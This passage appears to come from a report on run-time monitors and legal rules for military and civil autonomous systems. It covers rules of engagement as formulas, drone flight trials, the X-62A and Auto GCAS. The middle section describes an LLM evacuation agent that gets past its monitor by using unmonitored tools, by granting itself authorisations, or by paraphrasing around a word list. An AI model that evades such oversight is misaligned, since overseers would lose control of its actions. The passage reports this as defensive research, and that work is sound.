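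Moving from simulation to flight in crewed aircraft calls for further safeguards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly a full-size aircraft into formation with another. A control-barrier filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a boundary. A separate monitor would disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The lead aircraft could at first be simulated, so that an error in the network or the filter would not cause a real collision.

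## Law and rules of engagement as specifications

Most of the example rules so far concern distances, speeds and authorisations. Armed forces must also obey international humanitarian law, which governs how they may fight, and *rules of engagement*, the orders that define when they may use force on a particular mission. An engineer can write almost any of these obligations as a formula, but a monitor can check it only if the trace contains reliable facts for each of the formula's propositions.

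### Sorting the obligations

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for software that helps to run a military checkpoint. One forbids pursuing anyone outside the perimeter without authorisation:

G((*pursue* ∧ *outside*) → *authorised*).

A position, a map and a message log are enough to check this. Another rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. The formula G(*lethal* → *hostile*) expresses this rule, but no sensor measures intent. A camera can record a car speeding towards the barrier, but the driver may be an attacker or someone whose brakes have failed. Somebody has to decide which observations count as hostile intent, and the monitor then checks for those.

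Some rules can be only partly formalised. "Attempt de-escalation before containment or force" has the same form as the arming rule, but if "attempt" is defined carelessly, one second of loudspeaker noise would satisfy it. Another rule requires current sensor data to justify any potentially harmful action. A monitor can check that the data are less than two seconds old, but not that they justify the action.

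| Obligation | What the monitor needs | How far a formula can go |
|---|---|---|
| Area limits and time windows | Position, map, clock | All the way, if the data are accurate |
| Authorisation and release | Messages with sender and time | All the way, once someone has defined when an authority begins and ends |
| Distinction (attack only military objectives) | A classification of the target | The rule is exact, but the classification may be wrong |
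| Proportionality (no excessive civilian harm) | Estimates of civilian harm and military advantage | It can check that someone made the assessment, not that the assessment is right |
| Intent | Another person's state of mind | Outward signs only |

Requiring a minimum classifier accuracy doesn't ensure distinction, because the share of approved targets that are civilian also depends on the mix of vehicles present. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian vehicles, and 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military. It would label 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones as military. A monitor that permits attacks on vehicles labelled "military" would then approve 68 targets, most of them civilian. The same classifier would do much better against a column of tanks, where few or no vehicles are civilian.

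Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose military targets, uses the non-combatant casualty value, a numerical threshold for civilian harm taken from US military practice. A monitor can easily compare a casualty estimate with this threshold, but the threshold does not account for military advantage. With a limit of three, an attack expected to kill two civilians would pass even if the target were an empty lorry. The threshold is more useful as an authorisation rule that refers any attack above it to a more senior commander, provided nobody assumes that an attack below it is therefore lawful.

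### From the ethical governor to rules with exceptions

The idea of checking a weapon's decisions against the law before they take effect goes back to the *ethical governor*, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a separate module that vetoed a proposed action if it violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. The constraints came from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the module also had to ensure that force was proportional. It was therefore an early form of run-time assurance whose recovery function was to withhold fire. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Arkin's architecture also included options to constrain plans as the robot forms them and to transform an unethical action into an ethical one.

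*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticises the governor because it only restricts lethal responses that the weapon has already generated, cannot learn, and depends on people to adjust it. These are mostly advantages for a certifier, since a fixed module with a narrow task is easier to verify. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the more serious problem that the robot must classify the situation before it can apply any coded rule. The governor therefore has the perception limit described earlier.

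Later researchers kept the separate module but had it check the predicted outcomes of actions. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes a "consequence engine", developed by Alan Winfield and colleagues, that simulates the outcome of each possible action and filters out the unacceptable ones. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) states formally verifiable properties of such a robot. For example, the robot may choose an action that makes it fall into a hole only if every alternative would put the robot or a human in the hole, or make a human collide with something.

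More recent work allows rules to have exceptions. SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, and have the form "if ... then ... unless ... in which case ...". De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a program that enforces them while a robot is running. Their example is civil, a care robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals. One of its nine rules amounts to this:

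```
IF the patient stops exercising THEN wait a minute and display a new exercise
UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions IN WHICH CASE give encouragement
UNLESS the robot has already given encouragement IN WHICH CASE ask how to go on
UNLESS the exercises caused physical problems IN WHICH CASE stop and call the nurse
```

Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones hold. A patient who stops early because of pain therefore receives encouragement if the robot has not yet given any. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions and leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software.

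The same structure could be disastrous in a military order. An invented example is the rule "If a release is authorised, release, unless the aircraft is outside its area, in which case hold, unless civilians are near the target, in which case abort." Most readers would take this to mean that civilians near the target always prevent the release, but under the SLEEC interpretation they prevent it only if the aircraft is also outside its area.

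The enforcement program produced the expected response in all 750 test cases. The expected responses came from the same rules, so the tests show that the program applies the rules correctly but not that the rules are ethical. The check took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, during which the example aircraft flies about three metres. The rule engine's processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but was only a few milliseconds for rule sets of realistic size. The prototype on a humanoid robot did not yet implement delays and deadlines. De Sanctis and colleagues also warn that their rule set may be incomplete, in which case the robot could behave unethically without triggering any rule.

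### A medical evacuation in four steps

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies monitoring to military staff work. The simulated agent organises medical evacuations by calling software tools, for example to plan a route or share a casualty's record. A language model suits this task because evacuation requests and cargo lists arrive as free text, often written in a hurry. The armed forces buy such models from vendors and cannot retrain them, but they can control the interface between the model and the tools.

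The agent has to obey a standing order. Aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside their medical function. Casualty records may go only to facilities covered by a sharing arrangement, and only with authority for that particular casualty. Urgent casualties must be evacuated within an hour. The agent then makes four calls:

| Call | Considered alone | Fact that matters later |
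|---|---|---|
| 1. Request the protective marking | Permitted | The marking is in force |
| 2. Plan a route across the forward line | Lawful for a protected flight | The aircraft will leave friendly airspace |
| 3. Amend the cargo list | The cargo field still reads "cargo" | The free text mentions ammunition |
| 4. Cross the line | Lawful for a protected flight | The aircraft is now beyond the line |

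Together, the calls send ammunition across the line under a medical emblem. The cargo removes the aircraft's protection, so continuing to display the marking is improper use. It might also be perfidy, a more serious violation, depending on intent. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have the monitor block the crossing based on the marking, the cargo and the position, without determining intent.

To detect such combinations, they divide each order into three kinds of rule, which separate monitors check against the same trace.

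*Spatial* rules concern where aircraft and data may go. The monitor uses a single map of both terrain and computer networks. A landing zone must be at least 4 kilometres from a threat along any exposed path, so an exposed zone 3 kilometres away fails, while one 2.5 kilometres away passes because terrain shields it. If opening a data channel would put a casualty record within reach of a forbidden network, the monitor blocks the channel before any record moves. Kekatos and colleagues prove that the temporal logic they use for the other rules cannot express such reachability for networks of unlimited size. For a small, fixed network, an engineer could list every path in advance, but the list would be out of date as soon as a channel opened.

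*Temporal* rules concern order and deadlines. For example, a launch needs recent clearance and launch authority, and authority to share one casualty's record does not cover another's.

*Textual* rules concern the content of free text. The monitor searches for a fixed list of words that suggest personal details or military cargo. It also labels records for the other two monitors, which could not otherwise identify the ones that contain protected data.

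The framework combines the three results by taking the worst. It uses the four-valued scale from runtime verification, but here "presumably violated" means that the judgement is based only on a word match. Under the default policy, the system refuses definite violations and refers presumed ones to an operator, while under the precautionary policy it refuses both.

Before executing a proposed call, the system applies it to a copy of its world model, evaluates the rules there and discards the changes. It then executes the call only if the policy permits it. In a simulation, the model is the world, so the prediction is accurate. A real headquarters would have to keep the model up to date, because the check would not account for a bridge or data link missing from it.

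### What the combined monitor stopped

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of calls. They counted an attack as successful if it produced the forbidden outcome, and a legitimate sequence as a false positive if the monitor refused at least one call.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Spatial only | 78% | 0% |
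| Temporal only | 78% | 0% |
| Textual only | 78% | 0% |
| Spatial and temporal | 56% | 0% |
| Temporal and textual | 44% | 0% |
| Spatial and textual | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0% | 0% |
| A filter that judges each call separately | 67% | 33% |

The 11 per cent represents a single attack in which only a word match identified the record as protected. The default policy referred it to an operator, so the result in practice would depend on that person's decision. The filter in the last row had no memory, so it blocked legitimate transfers that someone had already authorised. It also missed most of the attacks.

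Zero successes in nine attacks are still compatible with a true success rate of about 30 per cent, so Kekatos and colleagues generated 400 random variations. The combined monitor missed no attacks and refused no legitimate sequences, which puts both error rates below about 2 per cent for variations of this kind. The single monitors missed between 71 and 85 per cent of the attacks, and the best pair missed 28 per cent. Tests on supply convoys gave the same results. Their attacks were deliberately copied from the medical ones, so these tests show that the method transfers to another task but add no independent evidence.

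The variations also exposed a mistake in the monitor. An earlier version refused all 33 legitimate attempts to open a data channel because one rule looked up the authority under the partner's name and another under the network. The nine handwritten attacks could not have revealed this because the relevant one contained no authority.

In another experiment, a simple planning program tried to deliver casualty records by the fastest route but was not given the sharing rules. Without the monitor, it delivered every record but broke the rules in 77 per cent of 400 episodes. With the monitor, it never broke them, but deliveries fell to 85 per cent. The monitor blocked at least one call in 308 episodes, of which 80.5 per cent still ended in a permitted delivery. In the other 60, no permitted facility was reachable. The 80.5 per cent figure depends largely on how often the researchers made a permitted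 facility reachable, so commanders should not expect the same rate elsewhere.

Only a minor part of the study used an actual language model, a small one with three billion parameters. When an attacker's instruction was hidden in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. The monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls in episodes without an attack and 2.4 in episodes with one. The model could try again after each refusal, but in a real evacuation this would cause delays. The rule checks took about five millionths of a second per event.

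### How the protection fails

Kekatos and colleagues also attacked the enforcement mechanism and found two serious gaps.

The first gap was that three tools could place a record on a network without passing the spatial check. An agent could copy the record to the forbidden network, or open the channel while no record existed and then create one. The rules were correct, but these actions bypassed them, much as the compromised controller did in the Guarded Swarms simulation. The researchers closed the gap and added a test that tries to misplace a record with every tool that can place one.

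The other gap was that the agent could issue its own authorisations. It granted itself permission to release a record, which satisfied the temporal rule. The corrected system records who issued each authorisation and ignores any from the agent. The proposition *current* in the example aircraft's release rule must likewise depend on a message that only the commander can send.

The guarantee does not cover actions outside the monitored interface or changes in the world that the system cannot observe. An attacker can evade the word list by paraphrasing, for instance by describing ammunition in words the list doesn't contain. The framework cannot express an obligation about the future, such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", so an agent could obey every rule and still leave the casualty waiting. The researchers designed the attacks themselves, against their own rules, and acknowledge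 that this makes the monitor look more effective than it is.

### Orders as executable legal instruments

To connect formal rules with the order a commander signs, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the two form a single document. A planner would write a mission plan in the usual military format and pair its paragraphs with machine-readable rules, each stating a condition, the act permitted or forbidden, and any notice required. The responsible officer's approval would put the text and the rules into force together. Software called a legal interlock would then allow, deny or refer each action before it happens, and record which version of the order it applied. On a drone or vehicle, the interlock would run on a dedicated chip.

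Their fictional example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. It carries the rules on board and rejects any manoeuvre that breaks them, even without a radio link. If its commander cancels the mission during a loss of contact, the drone stops only when the link returns or when it reaches a limit in the plan. For example, if the plan expires after 20 minutes without contact and the commander cancels it after five, the drone may continue for another 15 minutes. This may not matter much for a rescue flight, but for an armed aircraft the expiry limit determines how long it could continue an attack that has become unlawful.

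The proposal also covers rules of engagement. For selected types of attack, the weapon would need separate approval from several officers, such as a commander and a legal officer, so one compromised component could not authorise force. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a weapon executing such rules applies the commander's judgement to every engagement. This claim is too strong, because a commander who approves a class of targets in the morning has not assessed the particular vehicle the weapon finds in the afternoon. Elsewhere they state more cautiously that judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer, and that the weapon would still need a legal review.

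This is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues say that its central claims need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks. They are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not published quantitative results, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Kekatos and colleagues' findings suggest that the simulations should first test whether every action passes through the interlock and whether anyone can forge an approval.

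### Explicit limits and contested judgements

The case for formal rules is strongest when a system acts too fast for people to deliberate. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous systems, by analogy with the advance care directives that some patients write before they lose the ability to decide for themselves. Commanders would use simulations and exercises to work through possible situations with experts, then set explicit limits before deployment. After an incident, investigators could examine whether the limits were reasonable and whether the system obeyed them. Without written limits, the same choices may still exist in program code, where a lawyer is unlikely to find them. Devitt doesn't specify the legal requirements for such a directive, and she leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough to satisfy them.

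One objection to writing legal rules as formulas is that a formula can make a contested judgement look settled. Once an engineer has defined *hostile* as "approaches faster than 15 metres per second and ignores two warnings", hostile intent will appear in the log with the same certainty as a position, and a reader may not notice that a lawyer could dispute the definition. Exceptions involve similar choices. Fisher and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not permit drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, though many people would consider this an obvious exception. Members of a military coalition may likewise disagree about when an exception applies, but a monitor they share has to use a single definition.

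Supporters of formalisation can reply that writing a rule down exposes such disagreements. This happened when De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about their rules. One considered the rule on sharing patient data a legal requirement, while two others thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers adopted the first view, and their final table omits the dispute, although they published the interview transcripts. An assurance case for a weapon should record such disagreements next to the rule, where a certifier will see them.

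Another reply is to limit what the monitor claims. Kekatos and colleagues' system does this when it refuses the ammunition flight without deciding whether the flight is perfidy. It also records which monitors caused each refusal, so an operator can distinguish a word match from a breach of an area limit. Referring uncertain cases to a person preserves human judgement only if that person has enough time and information. There may be no time in the fast operations for which Devitt proposes advance directives. The safer default is then to withhold force, which does little harm on a patrol but may be fatal for soldiers under attack.

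If a rule allows the aircraft to release a weapon only over an enemy vehicle, a careful engineer would replace the proposition *enemy* with something that can be established from the trace, such as "a named officer confirmed this target from images less than two minutes old". The monitor can check the name, the target and the time. If the officer was wrong, the log will still be accurate, because it records only who judged the vehicle to be hostile and on what evidence.

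## Flight trials and the service record

In flight, a monitor has to handle late data, interrupted radio links and gusts, which a simulation may leave out. But flights are expensive, and researchers can't safely test a monitor by flying a drone at a real crowd. They have therefore tested many monitors on recordings or against simulated hazards.

The four trials in the table are civil work by DLR, the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, NASA and their partners. They are relevant to defence because military drones use similar sensors, autopilots and radio links.

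| Aircraft | Flights | What the monitor could do | Reported detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| superARTIS, DLR's research helicopter | Recordings only | Nothing, because the missions were over | All 12 boundary crossings |
| VoloDrone, a cargo drone | One test flight described | Inform the remote pilot | No figures |
| Parrot AR.Drone, a small quadrotor | Number not given | Check the log after landing | No figures |
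| NASA's octocopter | 61, then 54 | Log only, then command the autopilot | Two flights described in detail, no overall miss rate |

### DLR: recordings first, then a test flight

In *Towards Intelligent System Health Management using Runtime Monitoring*, Torens, Adolf and colleagues set out DLR's plan to introduce monitoring in stages. Engineers would first check recorded flights, which requires no change to the aircraft. Later, live monitors would inform the pilot, who has less feel for the aircraft at a ground station than on board and may notice abnormal behaviour too late to recover. Eventually, the monitors would also start emergency procedures.

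The superARTIS helicopter tests were at the recording stage. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues replayed sensor data from past missions at the original speed into a computer identical to the one on the helicopter. The monitor ran on a separate chip and received the data exactly as it would in flight. This setup tests timing and detection realistically, but it cannot test intervention, because the monitor cannot change a flight that has already been recorded. A flight test was scheduled when the paper was written.

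In one recorded reconnaissance mission, the helicopter crossed its boundary twelve times, and the monitor detected every crossing. For another recording, the researchers pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected satellite signals caused errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in its measured speed. The monitor reported 113 violations of the rules for the satellite receiver and 36 mismatches between the receiver's and inertial sensors' readings. Many of these 149 alarms had the same cause, such as too few satellites in view, so an operator would need the monitor to group them.

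The boundary rule as printed has a gap that these tests did not reveal. The rule draws a line between the aircraft's last two positions and checks whether it intersects a side of the boundary. If the aircraft flies due east or west, the rule requires the crossing point to lie strictly between two equal latitudes, which is impossible, so the monitor raises no alarm. It raises none afterwards either, because it checks only for crossings and not for whether the aircraft is outside. The mistake may be only in the publication, but a certifier could find it by testing the rule with one eastbound crossing.

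DLR and its partners later worked with Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric aircraft, on the VoloDrone, which can carry 200 kilograms for 40 kilometres. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, describe monitors for several tasks:

- recognising the phase of flight;
- predicting boundary breaches;
- checking battery and sensors;
- checking that a remote-control computer switches to its backup controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one;
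- comparing the positions that other aircraft broadcast with data from a second sensor, because an attacker can forge the broadcasts.

Some of these monitors did not reach a flight test. In the test flight, the monitor sent its results to the ground station, where the remote pilot could see them. This arrangement depends on the radio link, so it cannot protect an aircraft that has lost contact. Baumeister and colleagues treat automatic emergency manoeuvres as a possible next step.

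Their main finding about engineering effort was that the rules hardly changed between log analysis and flight, but the data arrived in a different format at every stage. They therefore left the tested specification unchanged and wrote a converter for each format. At start-up, the software checks that the data contain a field for every input the specification needs. This check can detect a missing altitude field, but not the unit errors described earlier.

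An outside company developed the remote-control system, and the researchers used a monitor to check it against the requirements they had given the company. A defence ministry could check purchased software the same way and include the results in its assurance case.

### IMDEA: a mission that fails without anyone noticing

A mission planner can come with a proof that its plan will succeed, provided certain assumptions hold. For a search mission, one assumption might be that a drone photographs the whole of each area it visits. If the camera points the wrong way, the drone still completes its plan and the operator believes that the area is empty. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. Such a failure would be just as serious in military reconnaissance or mine clearance.

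The monitor checks the drone from the command to take a picture until the camera confirms that it has finished. During that time, the drone must stay within one metre of its target position and tilt by less than three degrees. From a height of 20 metres, a three-degree tilt shifts the centre of the picture by about a metre. The monitor also checks whether the drone enters a no-fly zone and, if so, how far.

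The researchers flew a real Parrot drone carrying a small computer that recorded its data, and ran the no-fly-zone check after it landed. They report how much memory the check used, but not how many flights they made or whether the drone entered a forbidden zone. The flights show that the monitor can process real data, but not how accurate it is.

A more ambitious monitor could change the mission, unlike the one that used real flight data, but it ran only in simulation. It predicted the path of a fixed-wing aircraft patrolling three locations while the researchers increased the wind. On the second trip between two of the locations, the monitor predicted that the aircraft would miss its destination by more than 100 metres, so the system searched for a new path until it found one that worked. When the wind later became too strong, the system sent the aircraft back to its launch point.

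### NASA: 115 flights among virtual buildings

NASA's Langley Research Center tested monitors that took control of a real aircraft. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes the aircraft as an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot and a separate research computer. The test range had no buildings or people, so the researchers added virtual ones to the computer's map.

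| Hazard | When the monitor reacts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Satellite count or accuracy reaches a failure level | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Signal falls below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point and land |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 15 metres away | Hover |
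| Possible crash onto people | Depends on the chance of losing control and the expected casualties | Fly to the landing point, or land immediately |

A separate device, SAFEGUARD, enforced the boundary. It continuously calculated the path the drone would take if it lost all power and fell, and triggered an immediate landing if that path crossed the boundary. This is stricter than checking the drone's position, because a drone that loses power before reaching the boundary can still fall across it.

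In the 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the research computer only recorded the commands it would have given. In the 54 flights that followed, up to October 2023, it sent its commands to the autopilot. The pilot could cut this connection with a switch. After each intervention, the pilot flew the drone past the hazard and started the automatic flight again, so one flight could test several hazards.

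In one of the two flights described in detail, the monitors intervened four times. They twice stopped the drone near virtual buildings, once sent it towards its landing point because of a crowd ahead, and once triggered an immediate landing above a dense crowd. When a building and a crowd both required a response, the computer always responded to the crowd, because it gave landing a higher priority than hovering.

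This fixed order can create a new danger. A drone that sets off for its landing point while a building is less than 15 metres away may fly into it. Landing immediately in a narrow street full of people may also be the wrong choice if the drone can still fly away. The tests could not settle these questions because the pilot took over within seconds, and the researchers had not set out to evaluate the flight after the mode change.

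The other flight described in detail included two problems that seem to have been real. A telemetry signal to the ground station weakened for a moment, and the commercial autopilot reacted with its own safety function. The research computer's radio monitor checked a different link, the pilot's. Later, the research computer detected a low battery and ordered an immediate landing. The ground operator confirmed that the battery was low, but the pilot evidently considered the response too drastic, stopped the descent and flew the drone back towards the launch point.

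The researchers simulated most other hazards instead of damaging motors or disabling the autopilot. They gave the computer a constant wind speed of 8 metres per second, which raised its estimate of the risk of losing control. The flights therefore tested whether the system responded correctly to a given risk, but not whether it could detect a failing motor in time. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual hazards did not allow full validation. They report that the autopilot responded as expected in almost all cases, but give no rate for missed hazards or unnecessary interventions.

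Even so, this is the strongest of the civil trials, because the monitor's commands reached a flying aircraft. Recording the commands for a year before executing them is also a useful model for military programmes, because engineers can correct a rule that produces a wrong command without having risked an aircraft.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance to test learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes how a monitor limits the experimental controller. Engineers set limits on speed and other conditions that are stricter than those the aircraft can withstand. If the controller goes outside these limits, the system switches to a human pilot, who recovers the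 aircraft. A Calspan Learjet used for similar tests also has such a monitor.

The gap between the two ranges gives the pilot time to react. For example, if a structure can withstand 9 g and the monitor disconnects the controller at 7 g, a brief overshoot does no damage. But engineers learn nothing about how the controller would behave between 7 and 9 g, where a pilot in combat might want to fly.

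In April 2024, the Air Force and DARPA announced that learned controllers had flown the X-62A in simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The X-62A had made 21 test flights since December 2022, and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the controller with a switch, but according to the announcement they did not need to during the dogfights.

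This is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights and only the pilots' use of their switch. To judge the controller, a regulator would also need to know how many engagements there were and how many times the monitor disconnected it automatically. Without these figures, the regulator couldn't tell whether a flight with no pilot takeovers was one where the controller stayed well within its limits or one where the monitor often acted before the pilot had to.

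The monitor also had a limited task. A controller that stays within its speed limits can still fly into restricted airspace. Kerianne Hobbs, the AFRL researcher Castrejon interviewed, hoped to add a geographic boundary and described combining several safety systems as one of the biggest challenges.

The next generation of aircraft will not have a safety pilot on board. Two Air Force prototypes of uncrewed combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. If their controllers leave a safe range, either an automatic system or a remote operator who depends on a radio link has to recover the aircraft. The X-62A results support using monitors on such aircraft, but they cannot support replacing the pilot with an automatic recovery function.

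### How the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed by AFRL, Lockheed Martin and NASA, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014, according to Air Force Magazine, and on F-35s in 2019. Disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, AFRL, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

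As AFRL describes it, the system relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. It determines the aircraft's position and looks up the terrain around and ahead of it.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. The recovery consists of rolling upright and pulling up.
3. It compares this path with the terrain.
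4. As long as the path clears the terrain, the pilot keeps control. When the path is about to stop clearing it, the system performs the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The system therefore acts at the moving edge of the recoverable set. Suppose an aircraft dives towards flat ground at 250 metres per second, needs one second to roll upright, and then pulls up at 5 g. One g balances gravity, leaving about 4 g to bend the path, so the turning radius is about 1,590 metres.

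| Dive angle | Height lost during the one-second delay | Height lost during the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 65 m | 54 m | 119 m |
| 30° | 125 m | 213 m | 338 m |
| 45° | 177 m | 467 m | 644 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 796 m | 1,013 m |

As with the braking vehicle, a fixed trigger would work badly. A minimum height of 1,013 metres would cover the steepest dive but prevent pilots from flying low, while one of 119 metres would trigger far too late in a 30-degree dive.

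In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 125 metres every second. It would hit the ground if the system acted one second late, but acting one second early would interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up safely after attacking a ground target.

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists as design requirements that the system must prevent collisions with the ground and should activate only when necessary. Test pilots flew close to the ground to look for nuisance activations. In June 2019, for example, an F-35C flew a low-level route through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false collision warnings. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system. The override protects against a wrong activation, but a disoriented pilot could use it to cancel a correct one.

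### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

In June 2023, Castrejon reported that Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, so at least one of the aircraft must have had two people on board. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives the same figures. An older AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. These are running totals of the same events, so adding them together would count the same saves twice.

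Two of the saves came within four months of the first installations. Air Force Magazine reports that in one, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before the aircraft would have hit the ground. In another case, a foreign trainee lost consciousness under high g-forces. Thuloweit describes the trainee's later visit to the squadron that had tested the system in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

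Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious and alone in a diving aircraft, but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Even if investigators misjudged a few cases, the system would still have saved several people. No other run-time assurance system discussed here has comparable evidence from service.

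AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 collisions with terrain. Combined with the 75 per cent figure, this would mean it can prevent about 74 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The claim is about the system's capability, and the number of saves cannot confirm it. The measured success rate would be the number of saves divided by saves plus ground collisions among equipped aircraft. With 12 saves, a single such collision would reduce that rate to 92 per cent.

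The number of saves also doesn't measure nuisance activations. Twelve saves would be an excellent record with ten unnecessary pull-ups, but not with ten thousand. To compare the risks and benefits, a commander therefore also needs the number of nuisance activations per flight hour and the number of collisions the system failed to prevent.

The design suggests where such collisions could still occur:

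- The terrain database may lack a new tower or cable.
- Satellite navigation may fail, in which case the system stands down, as described earlier.
- A damaged aircraft, or one with a failed engine, may be unable to complete the climb.
- The pilot may override a necessary recovery.

These possibilities are inferences from how the system works, not known accidents. Protection also depends on maintenance. In March 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed technicians at Holloman Air Force Base repairing the system's components, almost twelve years after the first installations.

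### Why ground collision is a favourable case

This hazard is unusually suitable for a monitor because the ground is fixed and engineers can map it before the flight. The rule is also uncontroversial, since no mission requires a pilot to fly an undamaged fighter into the ground. A monitor that checks whether a target is hostile lacks these advantages, because the target can move, hide or use deception, engineers cannot map it in advance, and the rule is open to dispute.

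The recovery is equally simple, because the aircraft can nearly always climb and climbing nearly always leads to safety. The climb may expose the aircraft to enemy radar, but a crash would be worse. Because the system waits until the last moment, a correct activation disrupts the mission very little. A monitor that had to decide whether to abandon an attack because of possible civilian harm would need to act earlier and with less certainty.

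Auto GCAS also benefits from a capable primary controller. Castrejon quotes Hobbs as explaining that humans are the main controllers of the crewed aircraft. Trained pilots rarely fly at the ground, so the system seldom has to act. A learned controller might fly at the ground often, or might learn to rely on the recovery, as some simulated agents did in the spacecraft experiments. The same monitor would then have to handle many more difficult situations per flight hour, and its record with human pilots might not apply.

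By Weber's figure of 75 per cent, a quarter of F-16 pilot deaths have other causes, such as collisions between aircraft. The Air Force has developed a separate system to prevent these collisions and has worked on combining the two systems. Combining them is harder because the other aircraft is moving, and a climb away from the ground may take the pilot into its path.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

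The Patriot air defence system, by contrast, has to classify moving objects, some of which may be trying to deceive it, and its main action cannot be undone. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

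The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The battery received no identification signal from the Tornado, probably because the aircraft's transponder had failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to connect to the wider air defence network. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide.

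A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's identification system had performed poorly and that operators lacked a good picture of the airspace. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

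The following analysis of whether a runtime rule could have prevented the loss of the Tornado is an inference from the findings, not a conclusion of either inquiry, and its time limits are invented.

| Failure | Possible rule | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The transponder probably failed unnoticed | Warn the aircraft's crew if the transponder has not answered a test signal for 60 seconds | Probably, if the test was independent of the fault |
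| The battery was cut off from the network | Restrict firing after five minutes without contact | Possibly, but it could leave the battery defenceless |
| The missile criteria were too broad | Require the object's speed and path to match missiles that Iraq was known to have | Possibly, if the radar data and intelligence were accurate |
| Operators relied heavily on the software | None | No, this needs changes to training and displays |

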